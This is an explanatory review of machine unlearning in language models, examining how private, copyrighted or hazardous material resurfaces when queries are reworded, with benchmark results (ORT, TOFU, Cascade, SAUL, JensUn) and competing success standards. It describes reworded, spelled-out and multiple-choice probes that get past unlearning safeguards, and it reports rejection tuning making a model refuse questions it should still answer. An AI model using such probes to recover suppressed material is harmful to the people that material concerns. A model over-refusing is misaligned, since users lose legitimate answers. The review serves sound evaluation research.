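# How much leakage under rewording counts as failure when a language model unlearns private, copyrighted or hazardous material

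## What unlearning is and what leakage under rewording means

Machine unlearning tries to remove something a model learned in training without retraining the whole model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) traces its public appeal to about 2016, when experts began to present it as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Large language models widened its proposed uses, which now cover private records, copyrighted books and knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as eliminating the influence of chosen targets, and the capabilities that go with them, while preserving the model's performance on everything else.

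Material often comes back after unlearning. A model that no longer answers a question in one wording may answer it in another. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this failure under-forgetting in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*.

### How a model comes to hold text and facts

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the model processes a huge body of text split into small pieces called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed slightly more likely. Each sentence affects the model only through small changes to parameters that many other sentences have also shaped, and is not stored as a separate record.

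Sometimes those changes make one continuation so probable that the model can reproduce a passage. Researchers call this memorization, and call getting the passage out extraction. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books. By their measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that they could extract a nearly perfect copy of the whole book using only the first few words of chapter one.

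A model can learn a fact without being able to recite any one sentence about it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training text repeated a single statement of the fact, the models could often state it but failed to use it. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question. Training on 24 varied restatements and examples cut that gap to 3 or 4 points. So training on more phrasings of a fact lets a model use it to answer more kinds of question. Models presumably learn a real fact this way when it appears across the web in dozens of phrasings, which makes it harder to remove by training against one phrasing.

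A clerk can delete Susan's phone number from a database by finding her row and deleting it. Developers of a language model can find the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567" in the training data, but nobody has a clean way to find the parameters that encode it. Models also infer facts that no document states, which leaves developers no single sentence to delete. In an example from the 2024 paper by Cooper and colleagues, one text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer from these that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday.

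A model's failure to answer questions about a fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone from its parameters. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts, one after another, and found 54 cases in which it then failed every test question about an earlier fact. In the median case, 69% of the boost that training had given to the fact's own sentence remained. Later training caused this forgetting, not a deliberate attempt to unlearn, but a model that stops answering can evidently still retain much of what it learned.

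### What to lose, what to keep and what to compare with

In unlearning, the forget set is the collection of documents, facts or questions that represents what the model should lose. The retain set is the material it should still handle as well as before. In one experiment, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan-written wiki about them as the retain set. The material to lose and the material to keep can be closely related. Peleg and colleagues want a model to lose the number of seconds between liftoff and the breakup of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but keep the year of the shuttle's first flight.

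The natural standard of comparison is the never-trained model, which is the model that training on everything except the forget set would have produced. Retraining from scratch is the sure way to get it, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, judge this generally infeasible for large models, partly because of scale and partly because outside auditors cannot access the training data. Researchers therefore make the comparison on a small scale, with invented material.

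The miniature versions show that a model can correctly answer some questions about a document it was never trained on. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each written in a different style. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve more that appear nowhere else. A model trained on every document except the first would still be able to answer questions about the sixty shared professors. It would lack the facts about the twelve others and the first document's wording. A correct answer about a shared professor is therefore not a leak, but a sentence in the first document's wording is.

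Since retraining is out of reach, most methods adjust the finished model. The usual recipe pushes down the probability of the forget answers and holds the rest steady. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ),

where L is the ordinary training loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct text. Making L_forget larger is called gradient ascent, and used alone it tends to wreck a good deal besides the target, which is why the retain term is there. Other methods train the model to refuse, or disturb its internal signals when the topic comes up.

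Unlearning can aim at either removal or suppression. Removal takes away the effect of particular training data on the model's parameters. A developer who retrains a model from scratch without a certain paper on designing flu viruses has removed that paper. Suppression keeps material out of the outputs, whether or not the parameters still hold it. For example, a filter can recognise a smallpox-related formula that the model has written and withhold it from the user, without changing the model.

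Neither aim guarantees the other. A retrained model that has never seen Susan's number could in principle still produce those digits, because it has learned what phone numbers look like, and a user can put removed information back by typing it into the prompt. Most published unlearning methods for language models, including the recipe above, are forms of suppression. Cooper and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are more like the training that teaches chatbots to behave acceptably.

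### Two things "paraphrase" can mean

When researchers report that material survives "paraphrase", they may mean that someone reworded the question or that the model reworded the answer. A reworded query has the same meaning and correct answer as the original question but uses different words. A reworded output conveys the content of the source without repeating its wording.

Suppose the forget set contains an invented fact, "The town clock of Ostermere runs nine minutes slow," and an invented line from a story, "The harbour put out its lamps one by one, like a widow folding away the good linen." Unlearning either one can fail in four ways.

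| Query and answer | The fact about the clock | The line about the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Original query, verbatim answer | "How slow is the town clock of Ostermere?" brings "The town clock of Ostermere runs nine minutes slow." | "What is the line about the harbour lamps?" brings the line word for word. |
| Original query, reworded answer | The same question brings "It's nine minutes behind." | The same question brings "The port's lights went dark in turn, as if a bereaved woman were packing up her best tablecloths." |
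| Reworded query, verbatim answer | "By how much does Ostermere's public clock lag?" brings "The town clock of Ostermere runs nine minutes slow." | "Which sentence has the port going dark?" brings the line word for word. |
| Reworded query, reworded answer | "By how much does Ostermere's public clock lag?" brings "Nine minutes." | "Which sentence has the port going dark?" brings the version with the tablecloths. |

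Paraphrase leakage is the recovery of supposedly unlearned material through reworded queries. It covers the two cases in the table where the query changes. Regurgitation is output that repeats training text word for word or nearly so, and it covers the two cases where the answer is verbatim. For the clock, all four cases reveal the secret completely, however the answer is worded. For the harbour line, the wording of the answer is almost all that matters, because the writer contributed the widow and her linen, and the fact that some lamps went out is worth little by itself.

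Some benchmarks separate verbatim memorization from knowledge memorization. Lee and colleagues test the first by giving a model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one, and the second by asking questions about the content. *EvoMU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, uses the same split. The original benchmark computes both scores with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, so a correct answer in different words can score low and be mistaken for forgetting. Neither test asks the same question again in different words, so both could miss paraphrase leakage.

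The difference between verbatim and reworded output is a matter of degree. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, call an output near-verbatim if a small number of token substitutions, insertions or deletions would turn it into the source. In their example from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model given the start of a passage had a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation. The chance of producing either the exact continuation or one of two slightly altered versions was at least 36%.

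It is also not always clear what counts as rewording a query. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) asks for Stephen King's birth year, 1947, as a plain question, a blank to fill and a multiple-choice item. The blank is a fair rewording. The multiple-choice item only requires the model to recognise the right answer among the options, so a model that passes it reveals less than one that produces the year itself. Peleg and colleagues go further, with reverse questions (which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?) and indirect questions that refer to the topic only as "the disaster of January 1986". A reverse question has a different correct answer, so it tests related knowledge. An indirect question has the same answer but adds a step of reasoning.

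Residual leakage is the recovery that an evaluator's chosen queries still produce after unlearning, so a leakage figure can't be interpreted without the list of queries. It also depends on how one counts. Peleg and colleagues test 25 facts with direct questions in 15 variants each, or 375 queries in all. Suppose a model reveals five of the facts, each in response to only one variant. Its average leakage, the share of all reworded queries that recover the material, is 5 in 375, or 1.3%. Its worst-case leakage, the share of facts that at least one rewording recovers, is 5 in 25, or 20%. Average leakage describes the risk from someone who asks once, while worst-case leakage describes the risk from someone who keeps trying. The number of attempts an evaluator assumes is the query budget, which is part of the threat model, a statement of who is trying to recover the material and with what access,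 skill and effort.

### Who is asking, and who is hurt

The first example is a patient who asks for her record to be removed from a hospital's diagnostic model. The people likely to look for it already know her name, such as an employer or a former partner, and would type ordinary questions. One true answer in any phrasing is enough to harm her. Lee and colleagues point out that she could suffer even if the model never states a diagnosis, because proof that her record was in the training data would link her to the disease.

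A novelist whose chapters a chatbot can recite has a different complaint, which is that she may lose control of her work and sales of it. The person asking is usually a reader who wants free text, or someone who wanted help with an essay and received her paragraphs without knowing it. In a lawsuit, it may be her own expert, who feeds in opening lines on purpose. United States copyright protects her expression but not ideas or facts, so a chatbot that reveals who the murderer was does not obviously infringe her copyright. A close imitation still might, because courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar", a test with no formula.

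The third goal is to deny useful help to someone seeking hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a toxin. Usually no individual has asked for a deletion, and there may be no document to delete, since much of the danger lies in combining harmless pieces. Cooper and colleagues observed in 2024 that a school chemistry course contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat removing a capability as the more practical target for safety, and removing the influence of data as the one that often matters for intellectual property. The person asking is determined, will try many wordings and can also consult textbooks, and the victims could be any number of strangers. The relevant measure is uplift, the extra ability the person gains from the model beyond what he could do without it. Recovering a fact that is already in every library adds very little uplift.

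These people differ so much in persistence that a threat model suited to one can be useless for another. Ye and colleagues assume an adversary who sends plain natural-language queries to a model whose parameters stay private, an assumption they describe as very weak. It roughly fits the former partner but is much too mild for the would-be poisoner.

Suppose three unlearned models each leak information in response to 2% of reworded queries about their forget sets. The first reveals a patient's illness, the second retells a scene from a novel in new words, and the third gives a step in making a toxin. Researchers disagree about whether one standard for failure should apply to all three.

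## One standard for every goal or a separate one for each

The simplest rule would count any recovery through rewording as a failure, whatever the goal. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop answering "When was Stephen King born?" but the model still completes "Stephen King was born in the year ...". Anyone who types the second prompt gets the year as easily as before, so the developer has not met any goal that depended on hiding it.

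Ye and colleagues give the fullest argument for this rule. They use the term "form-dependent bias" for the failure in which an unlearning method suppresses knowledge in the format it trained on but much less in other formats. They argue that unlearning should be form-independent because any piece of knowledge can take endless forms and a malicious person can try as many as he likes. This argument starts from safety, where someone is actively trying to get around the developer. Applying it to a patient's deletion request or a novelist's complaint requires assuming that they also want the content to be unobtainable in every form, which supporters of separate standards reject.

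### What the ORT benchmark found

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT (Out-of-Distribution Robustness Test) to measure the bias. It asks about 200 famous people in four formats: a plain question, a blank to fill, a multiple-choice item, and a question that tells the model to spell its answer one character at a time. A model normally produces a word such as "author" as one or two tokens, while the separate letters are different tokens, so a method that only lowers the probability of the usual tokens doesn't suppress the letters. A multiple-choice item also avoids the usual tokens, because the model only has to produce a label such as "A".

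Ye and colleagues tried four common methods on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They applied gradient ascent and a more stable variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), to prose about the person. Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the person, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer such a refusal to its original answer. The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The table gives Llama 3's score before unlearning and the percentage by which each method cut it. The last row is Ye and colleagues' own method.

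| | Plain question | Blank to fill | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before unlearning | 46% | 77% | 71% | 42% |
| Cut by gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Cut by NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Cut by rejection tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Cut by DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Cut by concept redirection | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% |

Rejection tuning more than halved the chance of a correct answer to a plain question, but on multiple-choice questions it reduced that chance only from 71% to 67%.

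Gradient ascent and NPO left about half the original probability on both the plain question and the blank, which are fair rewordings of each other, and they did slightly better on the blank. They failed on ordinary wordings as well as unusual ones, so the table doesn't quite show that unlearning blocked only a particular wording. The biggest gaps come from the spelled answers and the multiple-choice items, and a multiple-choice item requires only recognition. But recognition can be enough to hurt somebody, because an employer who asks whether a woman has lupus, diabetes or HIV can learn her diagnosis if the model picks the right option.

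Some of the apparent forgetting was general damage to the model. Rejection tuning also cut Llama 3's scores on plain questions about the retain set by 48%, because the model began refusing questions about people it should still have discussed. In Mistral, NPO cut the score on spelled answers by 80% on the forget set and 72% on the retain set.

Concept redirection changes one layer of the model so that it treats one concept as another. For example, the model answers a question about Stephen King using what it learned about Donald Trump. On Llama 3, the method beat the other four in every format, and it cut no retain-set score by more than 8% on either model. It is still far from form-independent, since it cut the plain-question score by 71% and the multiple-choice score by 24%.

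ORT also compares each model only with itself before unlearning. A model that had never read about Stephen King would still guess some multiple-choice items correctly, so a successful method should score above zero, but ORT provides no way to tell how far above.

*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) found failures with even milder queries. It used only coherent English questions on the benchmark's own topic, such as Harry Potter questions for a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. Simple queries still either revealed the material or badly degraded the model's performance on what it should have kept. This supports a more modest single standard, in which every unlearned model must at least withstand ordinary, plainly worded questions, and particular goals may demand more.

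### Why the same leak can mean different things

The case for separate standards begins with the difference between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. The 2025 revision of Cooper and colleagues' paper lists five mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what lawyers and policymakers hope for. In most of them, a model would pass a leakage test without meeting its unlearning goal, or meet the goal and fail the test.

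If a law requires a developer to remove a person's record from the training data, suppressing the record in the model's output does not replace removal. The model's parameters may still hold the record even if no wording reveals it, so the developer may still be breaking the law. Testing with reworded prompts cannot detect this failure.

Removal does not guarantee suppression either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Those pictures included personal photographs from places such as Disney World, so the model can draw something very like Mickey Mouse. A company that deleted every unlicensed picture of Mickey from its training data might get the same result.

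A model can also produce information that its training data did not contain. If a model is retrained without a patient's record, it may still correctly infer her illness when a user enters her age, address and other public details, provided the training data covers enough similar patients. People can also use the same output for different purposes. An explanation of a chemical reaction may help a student with homework but give someone trying to make a toxin the step he was missing. The fifth mismatch is collateral damage, since removing one set of facts can change how a model answers questions about others.

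Cooper and colleagues write that if the patient objects that nobody asked for her consent to use her record, an inference about her may not be a failure, so long as it rests only on data whose use people agreed to. The model would then reveal her illness under rewording and still have honoured her request. The single standard doesn't allow for this. They also think it may matter whether somebody needed an atypical, adversarial prompt to bring the material out. This will seldom excuse paraphrase leakage, because people reword questions all the time.

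They advise evaluating a method for one legal or policy domain at a time. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025), a think tank, likewise reported after a roundtable that how well each unlearning method works depends on the goal. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi go further in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*, arguing that it is unclear whether the technical methods fit the ethical goals at all.

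### Untraining a document and unlearning a subject

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, think that the word "unlearning" covers two different problems. Untraining reverses the effect of having trained on a particular set of examples, the forget set S. It aims for the model that would come from training on the data D without S. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that S represents. It aims for the model that would come from training on D without S_full, which is every example in D that shows the same concept.

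An example with shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set holds two circles and a star, and the rest of the training data holds several more circles but fewer stars. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learned about circles from the remaining data, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning, it gets all three wrong.

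Triantafillou and colleagues classify privacy requests and the removal of particular copyrighted sentences as untraining. They classify the removal of dangerous knowledge or an artist's style as unlearning, because the developer has only some examples of the material and wants all of it removed. A method can succeed at one task and fail at the other. Goel and colleagues showed in 2024 that methods that remove the effect of corrupted data when the developer has found all of it fail badly when the developer has found only part.

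Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that gradient ascent and NPO stop a model from generating the target sentence but shift probability to other sentences with the same meaning. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure of NPO, because nobody had specified which of the two problems NPO was meant to solve. The answer seems to depend on what the forget set contains. A shift to other wording may be most of what a novelist wants when the forget set is her paragraph, but it achieves nothing when the forget set is one description of how to make a toxin, because the model can still describe the method in other words.

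In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve "machine unlearning" for cases where the developer specifies a forget set precisely and the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that set. They would call the other goals suppression, editing or refusal and test them differently. Their slides for the paper pair privacy with retraining, copyright takedowns with suppression, and safety with refusal.

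Making a model refuse to answer is often enough when the only aim is to control what users see, but not when somebody has a claim to the removal of the data's influence. Suppose a company trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematics solutions that a rival's model wrote, and later makes its own model refuse every question in that collection. The model reveals none of the solutions under any rewording, but it is still better at mathematics than it would have been without them, so the rival's complaint stands.

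### Three references for success

These disagreements are largely about what an evaluator should compare the unlearned model with. There are three candidates.

Under the never-trained reference, a model succeeds if it behaves as the never-trained model would. Neel and colleagues gave a standard version of this in 2021, and Triantafillou and colleagues use it as their definition of untraining. Let U be the unlearned model and N the never-trained model. Both are random, because two training runs on the same data give slightly different models. For every set M of possible models, the definition requires

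Pr[N ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ M] + δ and Pr[U ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[N ∈ M] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that the evaluator chooses. The smaller they are, the harder it is to tell the two kinds of model apart.

The condition limits a model's answers as well as its parameters, and the unlearned model can fail by stating a fact too rarely as well as too often. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If never-trained models never state a certain fact in reply to a certain question, the unlearned model may state it at most 1% of the time. If never-trained models state it 90% of the time, and so omit it 10% of the time, the unlearned model may omit it at most about 12% of the time, so a model that refuses to answer the question fails.

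Under the zero-output reference, a model succeeds if it never outputs the target material in response to any query in a stated set. This is the simplest reference to apply because it needs no second model. However, it also rewards refusals. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can bring a word-overlap score close to zero while taking the model further from the one that retraining would produce.

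Under the harm-limit reference, a model succeeds if the damage from leaks stays below a level that somebody has stated in advance. One simple way to write this is

n × p × h ≤ H,

where n is the number of people likely to try, p is the chance that one of them recovers the material within the query budget, h is the average harm that a recovery adds to what the person could have done anyway, and H is the limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold of roughly this kind. In the wording that Cooper and colleagues quote, risk is high if a model gives meaningfully better help that lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The weakness of the harm limit is that n and h are usually guesses.

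### The same fact in fifty other documents

Suppose Ilse Brandt resigned as mayor of the invented town of Ostermere in 2014. A former neighbour mentions this in a blog post, and Brandt asks a developer to delete the post from its training data. Fifty newspaper articles that also report the resignation stay in the data. After unlearning, the model gives the correct year in reply to 95% of reworded questions.

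The never-trained model would have read the fifty articles too. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure that Feldman proposed in 2020, the memorization score, which fits the case well. For a training example x with correct answer y, it is

Pr[a model trained on D gives y] − Pr[a model trained on D without x gives y].

If a model trained on the blog post gives the year 96% of the time, and one trained without it gives the year 95% of the time, the score is one percentage point, and deleting the post could change that rate by no more than this. Triantafillou and colleagues say the correct way to untrain such an example is to leave the model as it is.

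The verdicts change with the reference and with the facts of the case.

| Case | Never-trained reference | Zero-output reference | Harm-limit reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty newspaper articles stay in, and the model gives the year on 95% of reworded queries | Passes, because the never-trained model does the same | Fails | Passes, because anybody can read the articles |
| The same articles stay in, and the model always refuses | Fails, because the never-trained model would answer | Passes | Passes |
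| Only the blog post gave the year, and the model gives it on 20% of reworded queries | Fails, unless a never-trained model would guess it as often | Fails | Depends on what the year reveals and to whom |
| The fact is an illness, the fifty documents are copies of a stolen hospital file, and the model gives it on 95% of reworded queries | Passes | Fails | Almost certainly fails |

Yoon and colleagues agree with the judgment in the first row. They argue that if the information is also in data the developer was entitled to use, the retrained model and a correctly unlearned model should both be able to answer. A company that wants the model to withhold the information anyway has a disclosure policy and should describe and test it as one.

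The last row shows the danger in this position. Thieves put the patient's illness on fifty web pages, and the developer passes by deleting one. The fault lies in the choice of forget set, which is the difference between S and S_full. If the forget set includes every copy, the never-trained model has no source for the illness and the same leak counts as a failure. So a pass under the never-trained reference means little until the evaluator knows what the developer put in the forget set and how hard it looked for other copies.

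Drawing that boundary is difficult. Cooper and colleagues ask whether someone's request to remove pictures of herself should cover family photographs, or photographs where she appears in the background. Hazardous knowledge may have no such boundary, and Triantafillou and colleagues say their definition applies only where removing a well-defined part of the training data makes sense. That leaves the zero-output and harm-limit references for hazardous knowledge.

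### How determined a person to imagine

An evaluator also has to decide what kind of questioner to test against, and most unlearning papers don't specify one. When they don't, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* assumes the mildest reasonable questioner, while *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) tests how a method behaves against strong adversaries.

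Researchers also disagree about what the attacker can see. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) assumes the attacker can query only the unlearned model, which it considers more realistic because developers release only that model. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) argues, by contrast, that people who request a deletion have typically used the model before it and can use it again afterwards. By comparing the answers from before and after, they can better infer whether somebody else's record is still in the training data. One patient's deletion request can therefore expose another patient, and testing the model with reworded questions about the first patient would not detect this.

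These differences matter less for paraphrase leakage, because rewording a question takes no special access or skill. The most casual questioner and the strongest attacker can both do it, but the attacker will try more times. Average leakage is therefore the better measure for the questioner, and worst-case leakage for the attacker.

Settling the goal should also come before arguing about the attacker, because developers can't judge whether an attack has succeeded until they have defined what the model is supposed to prevent. According to *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), research on attacking and defending language models now deals with problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than earlier ones, partly because these models have no single task to secure.

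### Where the single standard holds and where it weakens

The single standard is most convincing when the target is a fact that appeared only in the forget set. Suppose one deleted document recorded that Ostermere's town clock was wrong by nine minutes. A never-trained model could state that figure only by luck, and a leak in any wording reveals the whole secret. A model that regularly states the figure fails under both the never-trained and zero-output references. Only the harm-limit reference might excuse it, because the leak harms nobody, but it would not excuse leaking a diagnosis.

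Defenders of separate standards can fairly reply that zero is still the wrong target. Asked whether the clock runs slow, a model that has never heard of Ostermere will be right about half the time. That is a reason to correct the score for guessing, but not to pass a model that gives the exact number of minutes.

Only part of the single standard applies when the goal is to unlearn copyrighted expression. If a reader can get a sentence from a novel word for word by asking in an unusual way, the model has failed. But an answer that only states the story's facts in other words shouldn't count as failure, because copyright doesn't cover those facts. A form-independent method, which targets content regardless of wording, would try to remove the setting, the plot and the murderer's name along with the prose. A model that mistakes Stephen King for Donald Trump can't recite *The Shining*, but it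 also can't help a student write an essay about it.

Cooper and colleagues also point out that none of the unlearning methods they describe can tell uses of a work that copyright law permits, such as parody and criticism, from uses it forbids, so broader suppression blocks more of both. Supporters of the single standard reasonably reply that close imitation can infringe too, so blocking only the exact words isn't enough. That supports a wider ban on similar wording, but it doesn't show that every answer about the book is a leak.

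The single standard is also harder to defend when the fact is lawfully known from elsewhere, as with the mayor's resignation. Its supporters' best reply is that almost nobody can retrain a large model without the material to see what it would have said, so a developer whose model leaks can always claim that a model never trained on the material would have leaked too. A test with reworded questions needs only the model being evaluated, and the developer can't dispute the result.

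Yoon and colleagues offer a partial answer for cases where full retraining isn't feasible. They ask developers to name the best available substitute and state what it does and doesn't stand for. The substitute could be a version of the model saved before it saw the forget set, or a small-scale retraining experiment. A developer can also count the documents in the retained data that state the fact. If fifty newspaper articles state it, that is good evidence that a model never trained on the forget set would also have given the answer. If the developer has neither a substitute nor a count, it seems reasonable to treat the leak as a failure, because only the developer could have shown otherwise.

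Ye and colleagues' argument started with hazardous knowledge, where it supports testing with many rewordings because a person seeking such knowledge will try them. It is less useful for judging the results. A model that reveals a solvent's boiling point on the third rewording fails a form-independent test, though a would-be poisoner could have looked that fact up. Another model may withhold every such fact but, once in a thousand attempts, explain the one step the poisoner couldn't work out for himself. The second model is probably more dangerous, despite its lower leakage rate.

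## Measuring how much survives rewording

To measure paraphrase leakage, an evaluator writes rewordings of each forget-set question, checks them, asks the model the reworded questions, scores its answers, and subtracts the score expected from a model that never learned the material. A mistake at any step can make an unlearned model look much safer or much leakier than it is.

Much of the recent evidence comes from TOFU, a 2024 benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors. Researchers train a small open model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10%. Because the authors are invented, researchers can use little computation to build a comparison model that never saw the unlearned pairs, by training the same starting model on only the remaining ones.

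### Writing and checking the rewordings

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a very wide collection of rewordings in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They took a linguists' list of 25 paraphrase types, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changing the word order, or turning a question into a request. One of the 25 leaves the sentence unchanged, as a control. GPT-5.4 applied each type wherever it suited the question, producing 52,916 rewordings of TOFU's 4,000 questions, about 13 for each.

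Skow and colleagues compared types of rewording to see which leave the most access. They unlearned 10% of TOFU with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, then took questions that existed in two types and checked which wording made the correct answer more probable. Rewordings that changed a modal verb ("can", "might", "should") made it more probable in 67.6% of their comparisons. The figure was 58.8% for rearranging the clauses, 58.1% for changing the kind of sentence, for example from a question to a command, and 41.7% for changing the word order.

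These are win rates, not leakage rates. A type could win every contest while the model gave the correct answer a probability of one in a million, as long as the probability was even lower under the other wording. Modal-verb rewordings had also won 77.7% of their contests before unlearning, so the model already did better on them. Only 28 questions had a rewording of that type. An evaluator can use the ranking to choose which types to include in a test, but not to decide whether a model passes.

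Changing only the script of a question can reveal that a model still retains a fact it seemed to have unlearned. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions typed in Roman letters. For one question about an author's genre, the model's score for the correct answer (a probability adjusted for the answer's length) fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question was written in the usual Hindi script, the score fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

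A good rewording keeps the meaning and the correct answer and gives no more help than the original, though the last condition is easy to break. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 TOFU questions. For each one, it used the original question, one paraphrase, three indirect prompts about the author, three prompts with blanks or cues, and three demands to reproduce the answer. This gave 11 prompts per question and 4,400 answers per model.

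The indirect prompts take the author's name from the answer the model is supposed to have unlearned. When the question asks for the name of a leadership writer born in Taipei, the indirect version is "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa", so a model that only repeats the name could look as if it had leaked it. When the question asks about the writer's genre, the same prompt doesn't mention genre, so a reply that leaves it out doesn't show that the model has forgotten it.

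The rewordings that GPT-5.4 wrote for Skow and colleagues carry a milder version of the risk, because it had access to the correct answers when writing them. That access probably helped it keep the meaning, but may also have introduced hints. A simple check is to test the never-trained model on every rewording. If that model does better on a rewording than on the original, the rewording probably contains a clue.

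Evaluators should also test the model on the reworded questions before unlearning, because some will be harder for reasons unrelated to unlearning. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) used a GPT model to paraphrase the 40 questions, 1% of TOFU, that a small Llama model was to unlearn. Before any unlearning, the Llama model answered 82.5% of the original questions correctly but only 50% of the paraphrased ones, because what it had learned depended partly on the exact wording. A low score on reworded questions might therefore mean that the model never knew the answer in that form.

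BLUR, a method that treats forgetting and retaining as two nested optimisation problems, cut the model's accuracy on the original questions from 82.5% to 36%, but on the paraphrased questions only from 50% to 49%. PDU, which forgets as much as it can within a set limit on damage to the retain set, cut accuracy on the original questions much further, to 8.3%. But the model still scored 36.7% on the paraphrased questions, nearly three quarters of its score before unlearning.

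SAUL, Choi and colleagues' method, stops training the model to forget once its loss on the forget set passes a preset threshold. It scored 1.5% on the paraphrased questions, which is a good result, but the test is weak. The scores are consistent with a single rewording of each of the 40 questions, and a fact that doesn't leak under one rewording may still leak under another. Choi and colleagues do not claim that SAUL holds up against adversarial prompts.

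### Counting the leaks

Suppose an evaluator has N facts and m rewordings of each. Let s(i, j) be 1 if the model reveals fact i in reply to rewording j, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average leakage A = (1 / Nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

worst-case leakage W = (1 / N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j).

The maximum in the second formula is 1 as soon as any rewording of the fact succeeds. A fact that leaks adds at least 1 and at most m to the total number of leaks, so the two measures constrain each other:

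A ≤ W ≤ m · A.

If a test uses 15 rewordings per fact and finds an average leakage of 1%, the worst case, meaning the share of facts that leak under at least one rewording, could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. It is 1% if the facts that leak do so under every rewording, and 15% if each leaks under only one.

Yu and colleagues report only averages. A model unlearned with their own method, Cascade, gave the exact answer in 0.10% of replies, averaged over the five kinds of query. That is at most six exact leaks in 4,400 replies, so the model gave the exact answer at least once for at most six of the 400 facts, or 1.5%. This bound is tight because there were so few leaks. For a model unlearned with SimNPO, the average was 5.38%, and the share of facts leaked at least once could be several times as high.

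In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a worst-case score as their main measure, counting a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of a question. They wrote 100 questions about the material to be forgotten, which was little-known history such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and had several language models produce 15 paraphrases of each. They ran each paraphrase once alone and once after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourages a model to answer rather than refuse.

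The worst-case measure made the unlearned models look considerably worse than a single question did. On the history questions, it raised the score of the original Llama 3.2 3B model by 31% and the scores of unlearned models by up to 43%. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, using nine paraphrases raised the original model's score by 17% and unlearned models' scores by 6% to 28%. Part of the increase has nothing to do with unlearning, because a model that has forgotten nothing also does better with more chances to answer.

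In Singh and colleagues' main comparison, the original model revealed 76% of the history facts in the worst case. After unlearning, it revealed 32% with DPO and SimNPO, 12% with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals on the topic, and 6% with NPO. Gradient ascent reached 0%, but the model could no longer answer any retain-set questions. JensUn, the method the paper proposes, trains the model to answer "No idea" and limits how much each training step can change the model. It also reached 0%, and retain-set accuracy fell only from 60.1% to 56%.

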